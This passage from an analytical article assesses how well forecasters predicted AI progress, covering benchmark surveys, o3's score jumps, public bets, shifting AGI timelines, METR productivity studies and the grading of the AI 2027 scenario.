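| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
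| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | about 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Four of the five benchmark results beat the median forecast, but two were so close to it that the direction hardly matters, and unbiased forecasters would underestimate at least four of five results 19% of the time. However, the forecasts did slightly worse than Epoch AI described. Epoch AI called the OSWorld forecast fairly close when the best score appeared to be 66.3%, but later corrected that score to 72.6%, which makes OSWorld a second clear underestimate after Cybench. The RE-Bench result may also be too low, since it comes from Gemini 3 Pro on only five of the seven problems, and other leading models might have scored higher.

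The large miss was on revenue, which respondents underestimated. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but even someone who knew the true figure, about $6.4 billion, and expected revenue to triple would have predicted $19.2 billion, and revenue grew almost fivefold. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating of the danger from chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear misuse from medium to high, which it did. Many doubted that models could give novices meaningful help. Respondents overestimated public concern, and a few who expected AI to alarm more than 5% of Americans were wrong by a factor of eight or more.

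Cotra came third in the survey with a similar record. On Planned Obsolescence, she reports that the forecasts she submitted on 13 December 2024 were too optimistic about every benchmark except FrontierMath. She predicted $17 billion in revenue. At the AI Futures Project, Jonas Vollmer expected too much progress on SWE-bench, and Daniel Kokotajlo and Thomas Larsen expected too much on RE-Bench. People who expect AI to transform the world soon can evidently overestimate its progress too.

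But these were not typical forecasters. AI Digest recruited them mainly through its newsletter and its posts on X. Half expected machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, while the median forecast in the large survey of AI researchers was 2047. If people this bullish were only about right on benchmarks and much too low on revenue, more typical forecasters would probably have been too low on both. So the AI Digest survey is weak evidence against the claim that superforecasters and the average researcher underestimate AI progress.

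The survey shows that a group can forecast benchmarks without much bias, and the respondents' views on AGI don't seem to have been the reason. Those who expected human-level machines after 2030 did about as well as those who expected them sooner, if anything slightly better. A person can expect AGI to arrive late and still expect benchmark scores to rise quickly, because they think the tests measure the wrong things. Epoch AI gives the example of Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the AI company Mechanize, who has argued publicly that AGI is decades away.

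Forecasters' errors vary by subject, but the survey shows that the pattern has changed. In Prieto's data, forecasters underestimated benchmark progress and, if anything, overestimated economic measures. In 2025 they were about right on most benchmarks and far too low on revenue, which Cotra calls the reverse of the conventional wisdom. A forecaster who had corrected for the 2023 pattern by raising benchmark forecasts and lowering economic ones would have done worse in 2025.

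### One model, several surprises

The timing of a forecast mattered at least as much as its subject, and o3 is the clearest example. OpenAI announced the model on 20 December 2024, a week after Cotra submitted her forecasts. Like its predecessor o1, o3 was a reasoning model, and it could use a great deal of computing power on a single problem.

The most famous jump was on ARC-AGI, a set of puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Each puzzle shows a few coloured grids before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. GPT-3 solved none in 2020, and GPT-4o solved about 5% in 2024. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the test, found that o3 solved 75.7% at a cost of about $20 a puzzle, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. If cost rose in proportion to computing power, the higher score would have cost over $3,000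 a puzzle, while ARC Prize could pay a person about $5 to solve one. A forecast of the best score would therefore have been judged against a very different result from a forecast of the best affordable score.

The effect on FrontierMath was almost as abrupt. On the log-odds scale, the rise from 2% to 24% covered 78% of the distance to the 40.7% that AI reached by the end of 2025, so most of what the survey asked people to predict for the year had happened before the year began. OpenAI's 24% was generous, since the version it released in April 2025 scored only about 10% in outside tests. But even a rise to 10% would cover about half the distance.

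Only 138 of the survey respondents on the leaderboard answered before the announcement, and 275 answered after it. The later group could start from 24% on FrontierMath, so forecasting 40% required only a modest extrapolation. Their forecasts are good evidence that people can follow a trend once a new method has appeared, but not that they can predict the method itself.

A forecaster can miss a sudden jump without being biased. Suppose that each year has a one-in-four chance of a breakthrough that sends scores far above the ordinary range. Scores should still exceed a sound median forecast half the time. They will exceed it in every breakthrough year, which is a quarter of all years, so they should exceed it in only a third of ordinary years. A good forecaster would therefore be slightly too high in half of all years, slightly too low in a quarter and far too low in the other quarter. This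 person would look badly biased if we added up the size of the misses, even though the forecasts were too high as often as they were too low.

By the same arithmetic, if forecasters are merely failing to predict rare jumps, their medians should usually be a little too high between jumps. Cotra's 2025 benchmark forecasts and the survey's forecast for SWE-bench fit that pattern. The LEAP panel's low forecasts in 2025 and 2026 don't, because the panellists made them well after reasoning models had arrived. Surprises have also come often, with Minerva in 2022, GPT-4 in 2023 and o3 in 2024, so a forecaster who treats each one as a one-off will keep underestimating progress.

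### Public bets

Some well-known bets suggest that sceptics of AI progress do worst when they bet on tests. In January 2023 the economist Bryan Caplan bet Matthew Barnett, who also wrote the Metaculus question on MATH, that no AI would be able to earn As on five of six of his economics exams by 30 January 2029. ChatGPT had just earned a D on one of them. Within about two months, GPT-4 earned an A on the same exam, which removed Caplan's reason for expecting to win, although the deadline is still more than two years away.

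Barnett had been on the other side the year before. In 2022 he and Tamay Besiroglu, another AI forecaster, offered to bet against people who expected AGI soon, using a list of milestones with deadlines in 2026 and 2030. Four were test results:

- over 80% on every subject in MMLU
- over 90% on MATH without a calculator
- over 80% on the competition-level problems in APPS, a programming benchmark
- gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

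The other tests were an enormous or billion-dollar training run, a robot that could wash dishes and put them away at close to human speed without breaking any, and a Tesla that could drive itself with less than one major mistake per 100,000 miles. One reader who worked with robots expected only the training run to happen by 2030. AI passed 90% on MATH in 2024 and reached gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in 2025, both more than four years before that deadline, so the reader was wrong about at least two of the tests.

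Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of language models, was more careful about what he bet on. At the end of 2024 he bet Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. Few of the tasks resemble an exam. They include writing a Pulitzer-worthy book, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code, and making a Nobel-worthy scientific discovery. If Marcus loses, he gives $2,000 to a charity that Brundage chooses. If he wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to one that Marcus chooses. On the money alone, Brundage would need to be 91% confident of winning to break even. The bet has a year left, and its result may be harder to accept than an exam grade because judges must decide what counts as worthy of a prize.

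Bets on test scores are the quickest to settle. A score passes 90% on a particular day, while people can argue for years about whether a robot is reliable or a discovery is important. So although sceptics lose on tests, the bets that are still open can't yet count as wins for them. A sceptic who had avoided tests in 2025 and bet instead that AI companies' revenue would no more than triple would also have lost.

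## The case that forecasts now run ahead of events

Most forecasters expect AGI much sooner than they did in 2020. Nobody can check the new dates yet, but we can look at why forecasters changed their estimates and how well they predicted AI's usefulness in ordinary work, where critics think expectations are most inflated.

### How AGI dates have moved

| Forecasters | Milestone | Median date (when they gave it) |
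|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts surveys | Machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2061 (2016), 2060 (2022), 2047 (2023) |
| Cotra | AI changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did | about 2050 (2020), about 2040 (2022) |
| Metaculus, easier question | One system passes several tests, including school maths and a hard video game | 2050 (early 2020), October 2042 (2022), January 2026 (2023) |
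| Metaculus, harder question | One system passes a long Turing test and several other tests | April 2030 (November 2026) |
| LEAP experts | AI beats strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work | 2050 (2026) |

AI Impacts asked researchers the same question three times. The median forecast barely moved in the first six years, then came 13 years closer in little more than a year, during which OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4. New evidence is the obvious explanation, though the 2023 survey also invited people from six conferences and journals instead of two.

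The dates depend heavily on wording. Some respondents gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance, while others gave probabilities for fixed years, and the second method produced later dates. The much later date of 2116 came from asking about occupations instead of tasks, even though respondents were all told to consider what was feasible, not what businesses would adopt. But the wording stayed the same between surveys, so it can't explain why the dates changed.

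Cotra's original date came from a report on how much computing power it would take to train a transformative system. When she moved it ten years closer in August 2022, she cited continued progress and a few surprisingly fast results. But she had also lowered her threshold for a transformative system, because she now pictured AI that first automates AI research and so speeds up later progress. She also now thought that kinds of training that need less computing power might be enough. So her revision came partly from events and partly from rethinking the question.

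The Metaculus crowd changed its forecast most dramatically. The Decoder describes its easier question, which requires a single system to solve the maths section of the SAT, explore all 24 rooms of the game *Montezuma's Revenge* and explain how it works. The median forecast date moved sixteen years closer within about a year. One forecaster had doubted that anyone would bother to build a system that both handled language and played games. In May 2022 DeepMind released Gato, which did both, and the forecaster moved their date from 2034 to 2026. That was sensible, but Gato was mostly evidence about the question's odd requirements. Before that, the crowd's date had moved later, from about 2032 in late 2020 to 2047 in October 2021, without any obvious bad news.

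Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) is the harder question. A system must pass a two-hour Turing test, in which judges try to tell it from a person, and must also assemble a complicated model car. An old copy of the page, with about 1,500 forecasters, gives a median of 4 April 2030. The median later slipped to July 2033. By mid-November 2026 it was back at 15 April 2030, eleven days later than in the old copy, so the crowd's forecast had not moved earlier overall. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a play-money market with the same rules, gives 2036, but that is an average, which a few very late dates can make years later.

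LEAP's experts are more cautious still. The Forecasting Research Institute asked them when most of the panel would agree that AGI exists, defined as a commercial system that beats the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Their median answer was 2050, assuming this happens before 2100, which the median expert thought 80% likely. Without that assumption, the figures imply only about a 40% chance by 2050 and a median in the late 2050s. Superforecasters gave 2047, also assuming it happens before 2100, so any overcorrection among forecasters does not extend to these two groups.

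### The revision of November 2026

The AI Futures Project is a better candidate for forecasting ahead of events, since its members now expect AI to surpass the best human AI researchers in 2027. They have moved their dates both earlier and later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explains that Daniel Kokotajlo, the scenario's lead author, moved his median date for a runaway acceleration of AI progress from 2027 to 2028 while the group was still writing the scenario.

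The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the other way. Kokotajlo's median for an AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers went from late 2029 to mid-2028. New METR results had convinced him that time horizons were doubling every four months, not every five and a half. He had also cut the time horizon he thought such an AI would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him so much. At four months per doubling, that cut accounts for about six months, or around a third of the revision, and the rest was based on measurements.

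The November update relies mainly on one investigation, an 11-week METR study of whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. METR used internal performance data, staffing figures, surveys and about 15 interviews. It estimated that the company was improving its models at about twice its earlier pace, and that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues take this to mean that AI alone had multiplied the pace by 1.7. Less than three months earlier, the chance of a figure that high by November was below 4% even in their most aggressive model. If METR's estimate is right, a large revision was justified.

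That estimate is uncertain, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) notes that the acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when other companies' models are included. If AI accounts for 80% of the acceleration on a logarithmic scale, its contribution is a factor of about 1.7 (2^0.8) for a doubling, but only 1.3 for an acceleration of 1.4.

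Lifland and colleagues also tried several simpler extrapolations, which mostly put the milestone between mid-2027 and mid-2028. These aren't independent confirmation, because one uses workers' own estimates of how much AI helps them, another uses a graph Anthropic published about its own automation, and others build on METR's figure. Two weeks later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, added METR's evidence from publicly available models, but warned that these models' abilities are getting harder to measure. So the revision followed new evidence, but most of it comes from one company.

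### Test scores and useful work

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor made the best-known case for slower expectations in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They argue that tests exaggerate AI's usefulness because they leave out the hard-to-measure parts of a job. A model may pass the bar exam, but lawyers don't spend their days answering exam questions. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect organisations to take decades to adopt AI. Other critics, including Marcus, add that AI company leaders have a financial interest in predicting AGI soon. If they are all correct, anyone who moved their AGI forecasts earlier because of test scores and executives' predictions has probably overcorrected.

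The critics' best experimental evidence comes from a trial of AI coding tools. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) recruited 16 developers to complete 246 real tasks in projects they had worked on for an average of five years. A simulated coin toss determined whether they could use AI for each task. The developers predicted that AI would cut completion time by 24%, while economists predicted 39% and machine-learning experts 38%. But tasks took 19% longer with AI, and afterwards the developers still believed it had cut their time by 20%.

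Every group therefore got even the direction wrong. The estimate was uncertain, with a 95% interval from 2% to 39% longer, and the setting was hard for AI because the developers knew their projects so well. But the experts had read detailed descriptions of the setting before forecasting.

METR (2026) tried to repeat the trial with newer tools from August 2025. Ten of the original developers took 18% less time with AI, and 47 new ones took 4% less, although both confidence intervals included no effect. Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and between 30% and 50% said they had held back tasks for this reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. METR thinks the true benefit was probably larger than it measured, but can't say by how much.

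People's own estimates are higher, but hard to trust. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had made their work 1.3 times as valuable in March 2025 and twice as valuable in March 2026, and they expected 2.5 times by March 2027. Yet METR's trial measured a slowdown over a period that included March 2025. The survey asked different people a different question, but METR's own staff, who knew about the trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. InfoQ's *Developers Reporting Double-Digit Weekly Time Savings From AI Fell* (2026) reports the opposite trend in a survey by the software company Atlassian, where the share of developers who said AI saved them at least ten hours a week dropped from 68% to 26% in a year.

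Records of finished work are more reliable than either survey. Epoch AI analysed 7,524 changes made to the public code of Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, between April 2025 and June 2026. On a small but growing share of days, a contributor produced work that would take an experienced developer more than 24 hours without AI. AI models made those time estimates, and people who build an AI coding tool are not typical users of one. Still, the records add to the evidence from tests that AI can do long tasks. The 2025 trial found a real overestimate of AI tools, but developers soon replaced those tools with much better ones.

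### How quickly people adopt AI

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent for slow adoption is electricity, which took about 40 years to make factories much more productive because owners had to redesign the buildings around it. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, found a small version of the same problem at 718 companies. Coding agents made programmers more productive, but the companies' software output rose by less. Colleagues still had to review the code, and they took longer, left more comments and sent more of it back.

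AI companies' revenue is the best evidence against slow adoption. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading companies' revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, and was growing at an eightfold annual rate in 2026. Customers are not taking decades to buy AI, but a company can buy coding agents long before it has reorganised its code reviews to benefit from them, so sales can grow quickly while output grows slowly.

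Self-driving cars are the usual example of forecasts that ran ahead of events. In 2016 John Zimmer, the president of Lyft, predicted that autonomous cars would provide most of the company's rides within five years. In April 2019 Elon Musk said that Tesla would have over a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Both predictions were badly wrong. Yet Alphabet's Waymo opened a driverless service to the public in part of Phoenix in October 2020, and in February 2026 it said it was providing more than 400,000 paid rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. The technology worked in one place at roughly the promised time, but more than five years later it was still far from providing most rides.

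Forecasts for other physical tasks have also been too early. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compares the first AI Impacts survey with what happened. Researchers surveyed in 2016 expected a machine to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, but none had done so when the article came out. They expected AI to write simple sorting programs by 2026, and it did so in 2021. A car or a robot has to be safe in almost every situation before anyone can use it widely, whereas a programmer can throw away bad code and try again. The missed forecasts for physical tasks are therefore a good reason to doubt early dates for robots, but a weaker reason to doubt them for automated AI research, which happens mostly on computers and inside companies eager to adopt it.

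### Company leaders' predictions

The AI Forecast Ledger, which grades prominent public predictions, had settled five by September 2026 and marked four as missed. Elon Musk had predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had predicted that AI would be writing 90% of code by then. Sam Altman of OpenAI had expected agents to join the workforce in 2025. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists. The one prediction marked as correct was that AI would win gold at the Mathematical Olympiad.

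Five predictions are a small sample, and the site chooses the most prominent ones, which are probably bolder than average. Some of the grades are also debatable. *AI 2027* predicted that coding agents would begin to transform programming in 2025, which is close to what Altman said. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) judge that prediction fairly accurate, partly because the annualized revenue of Anthropic's Claude Code had passed $500 million by September 2025. They had an interest in giving themselves a good grade, but the revenue figure still supports their judgment.

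In its most ambitious prediction, now nearly due, Anthropic expected "powerful AI", with abilities matching Nobel laureates' in most fields, by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* praised the company for making a prediction at all, but put the chance that it would come true at about 6%.

Company leaders' interest in bold dates is a good reason to discount their word, but it doesn't explain why people without that interest have moved their dates closer. The AI Futures Project wants companies to pause or slow the development of frontier AI, and it gives only slight weight to company researchers' predictions. Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt, another independent forecaster, has moved his dates later when the evidence pointed that way. Greenblatt (2025), in *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, says he had seen good arguments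 that models might complete eight-hour tasks half the time by August 2025. They couldn't, even though METR's time horizon was doubling every 135 days, about 50% faster than the historical pace of 210 days.

### Kokotajlo's two scenarios

Kokotajlo wrote *What 2026 Looks Like* in 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT. Nardo credits it with predicting that chatbots would learn to write notes to themselves while reasoning and then become agents, and that the largest training run of 2024 would use about 5×10²⁵ computing operations. It also predicted a surge of AI propaganda, AI that changed people's political views, and an internet split into separate ideological versions. Kokotajlo accepts that he was largely wrong about propaganda and probably wrong about persuasion, and the split never happened. These errors overestimated AI's social effects rather than its abilities.

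*AI 2027* gave much more precise numbers, so its authors could measure how far reality had fallen behind. They compare how long it took to reach a given level in the scenario and in reality. For example, the scenario began in April 2025 and had a company worth $500 billion by June. OpenAI reached that value in October, so what took two months in the scenario took about six in reality, which is roughly a third of the predicted pace.

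In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo combined such figures across categories and got about 65%. Counting each prediction equally would have given an average of 75% and a median of 84%, but they considered that less informative. By July, new data had raised their preferred figure to about 75%. The scenario has AI go from automating all coding to superintelligence during 2027. That would happen between late 2027 and mid-2029 at 65% of the scenario's pace, or between about August 2027 and December 2028 at 75%.

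OpenAI's revenue slightly exceeded the scenario's prediction, at about $20 billion a year against $18 billion. The score on SWE-bench Verified was far behind, reaching 74.5% by mid-2025 instead of the predicted 85%. Second Thoughts, a blog about AI, objected that the 65% mostly reflected benchmarks and data centres, and that AI's effect on the speed of software research was only 17% of what the scenario had predicted. One of the authors replied that revenue, which reflects usefulness to customers, had since overtaken the prediction.

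A note added to *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) explains that the scenario followed its authors' most likely year, not their later medians, so a pace below 100% doesn't show that they were overoptimistic. Suppose someone gives AGI a 20% chance of arriving in 2027, 15% in 2028, 10% in 2029 and 5% in each of the next eleven years. The most likely year is 2027, but the median is the end of 2030. Lifland acknowledges in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), an AXRP podcast interview, that detail makes any one story even less likely. Scott Alexander, a co-author, suggested on Astral Codex Ten that readers think of the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed.

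Kokotajlo's own median at publication was 2028. In April 2025, the middle of 2027 was 27 months away and the middle of 2028 was 39 months away, so steady progress towards his median would have received a grade of about 70%. The actual grades were 65% and 75%. Some of his co-authors had medians in the early 2030s, so progress was faster than they expected.

AI's acceleration of AI research was the weakest result for *AI 2027* in February, and it has changed the most since. Using METR's November estimate, Lifland and colleagues put it five months ahead of the scenario. If the lower estimate of 1.4 is closer to the truth, much of that lead disappears.
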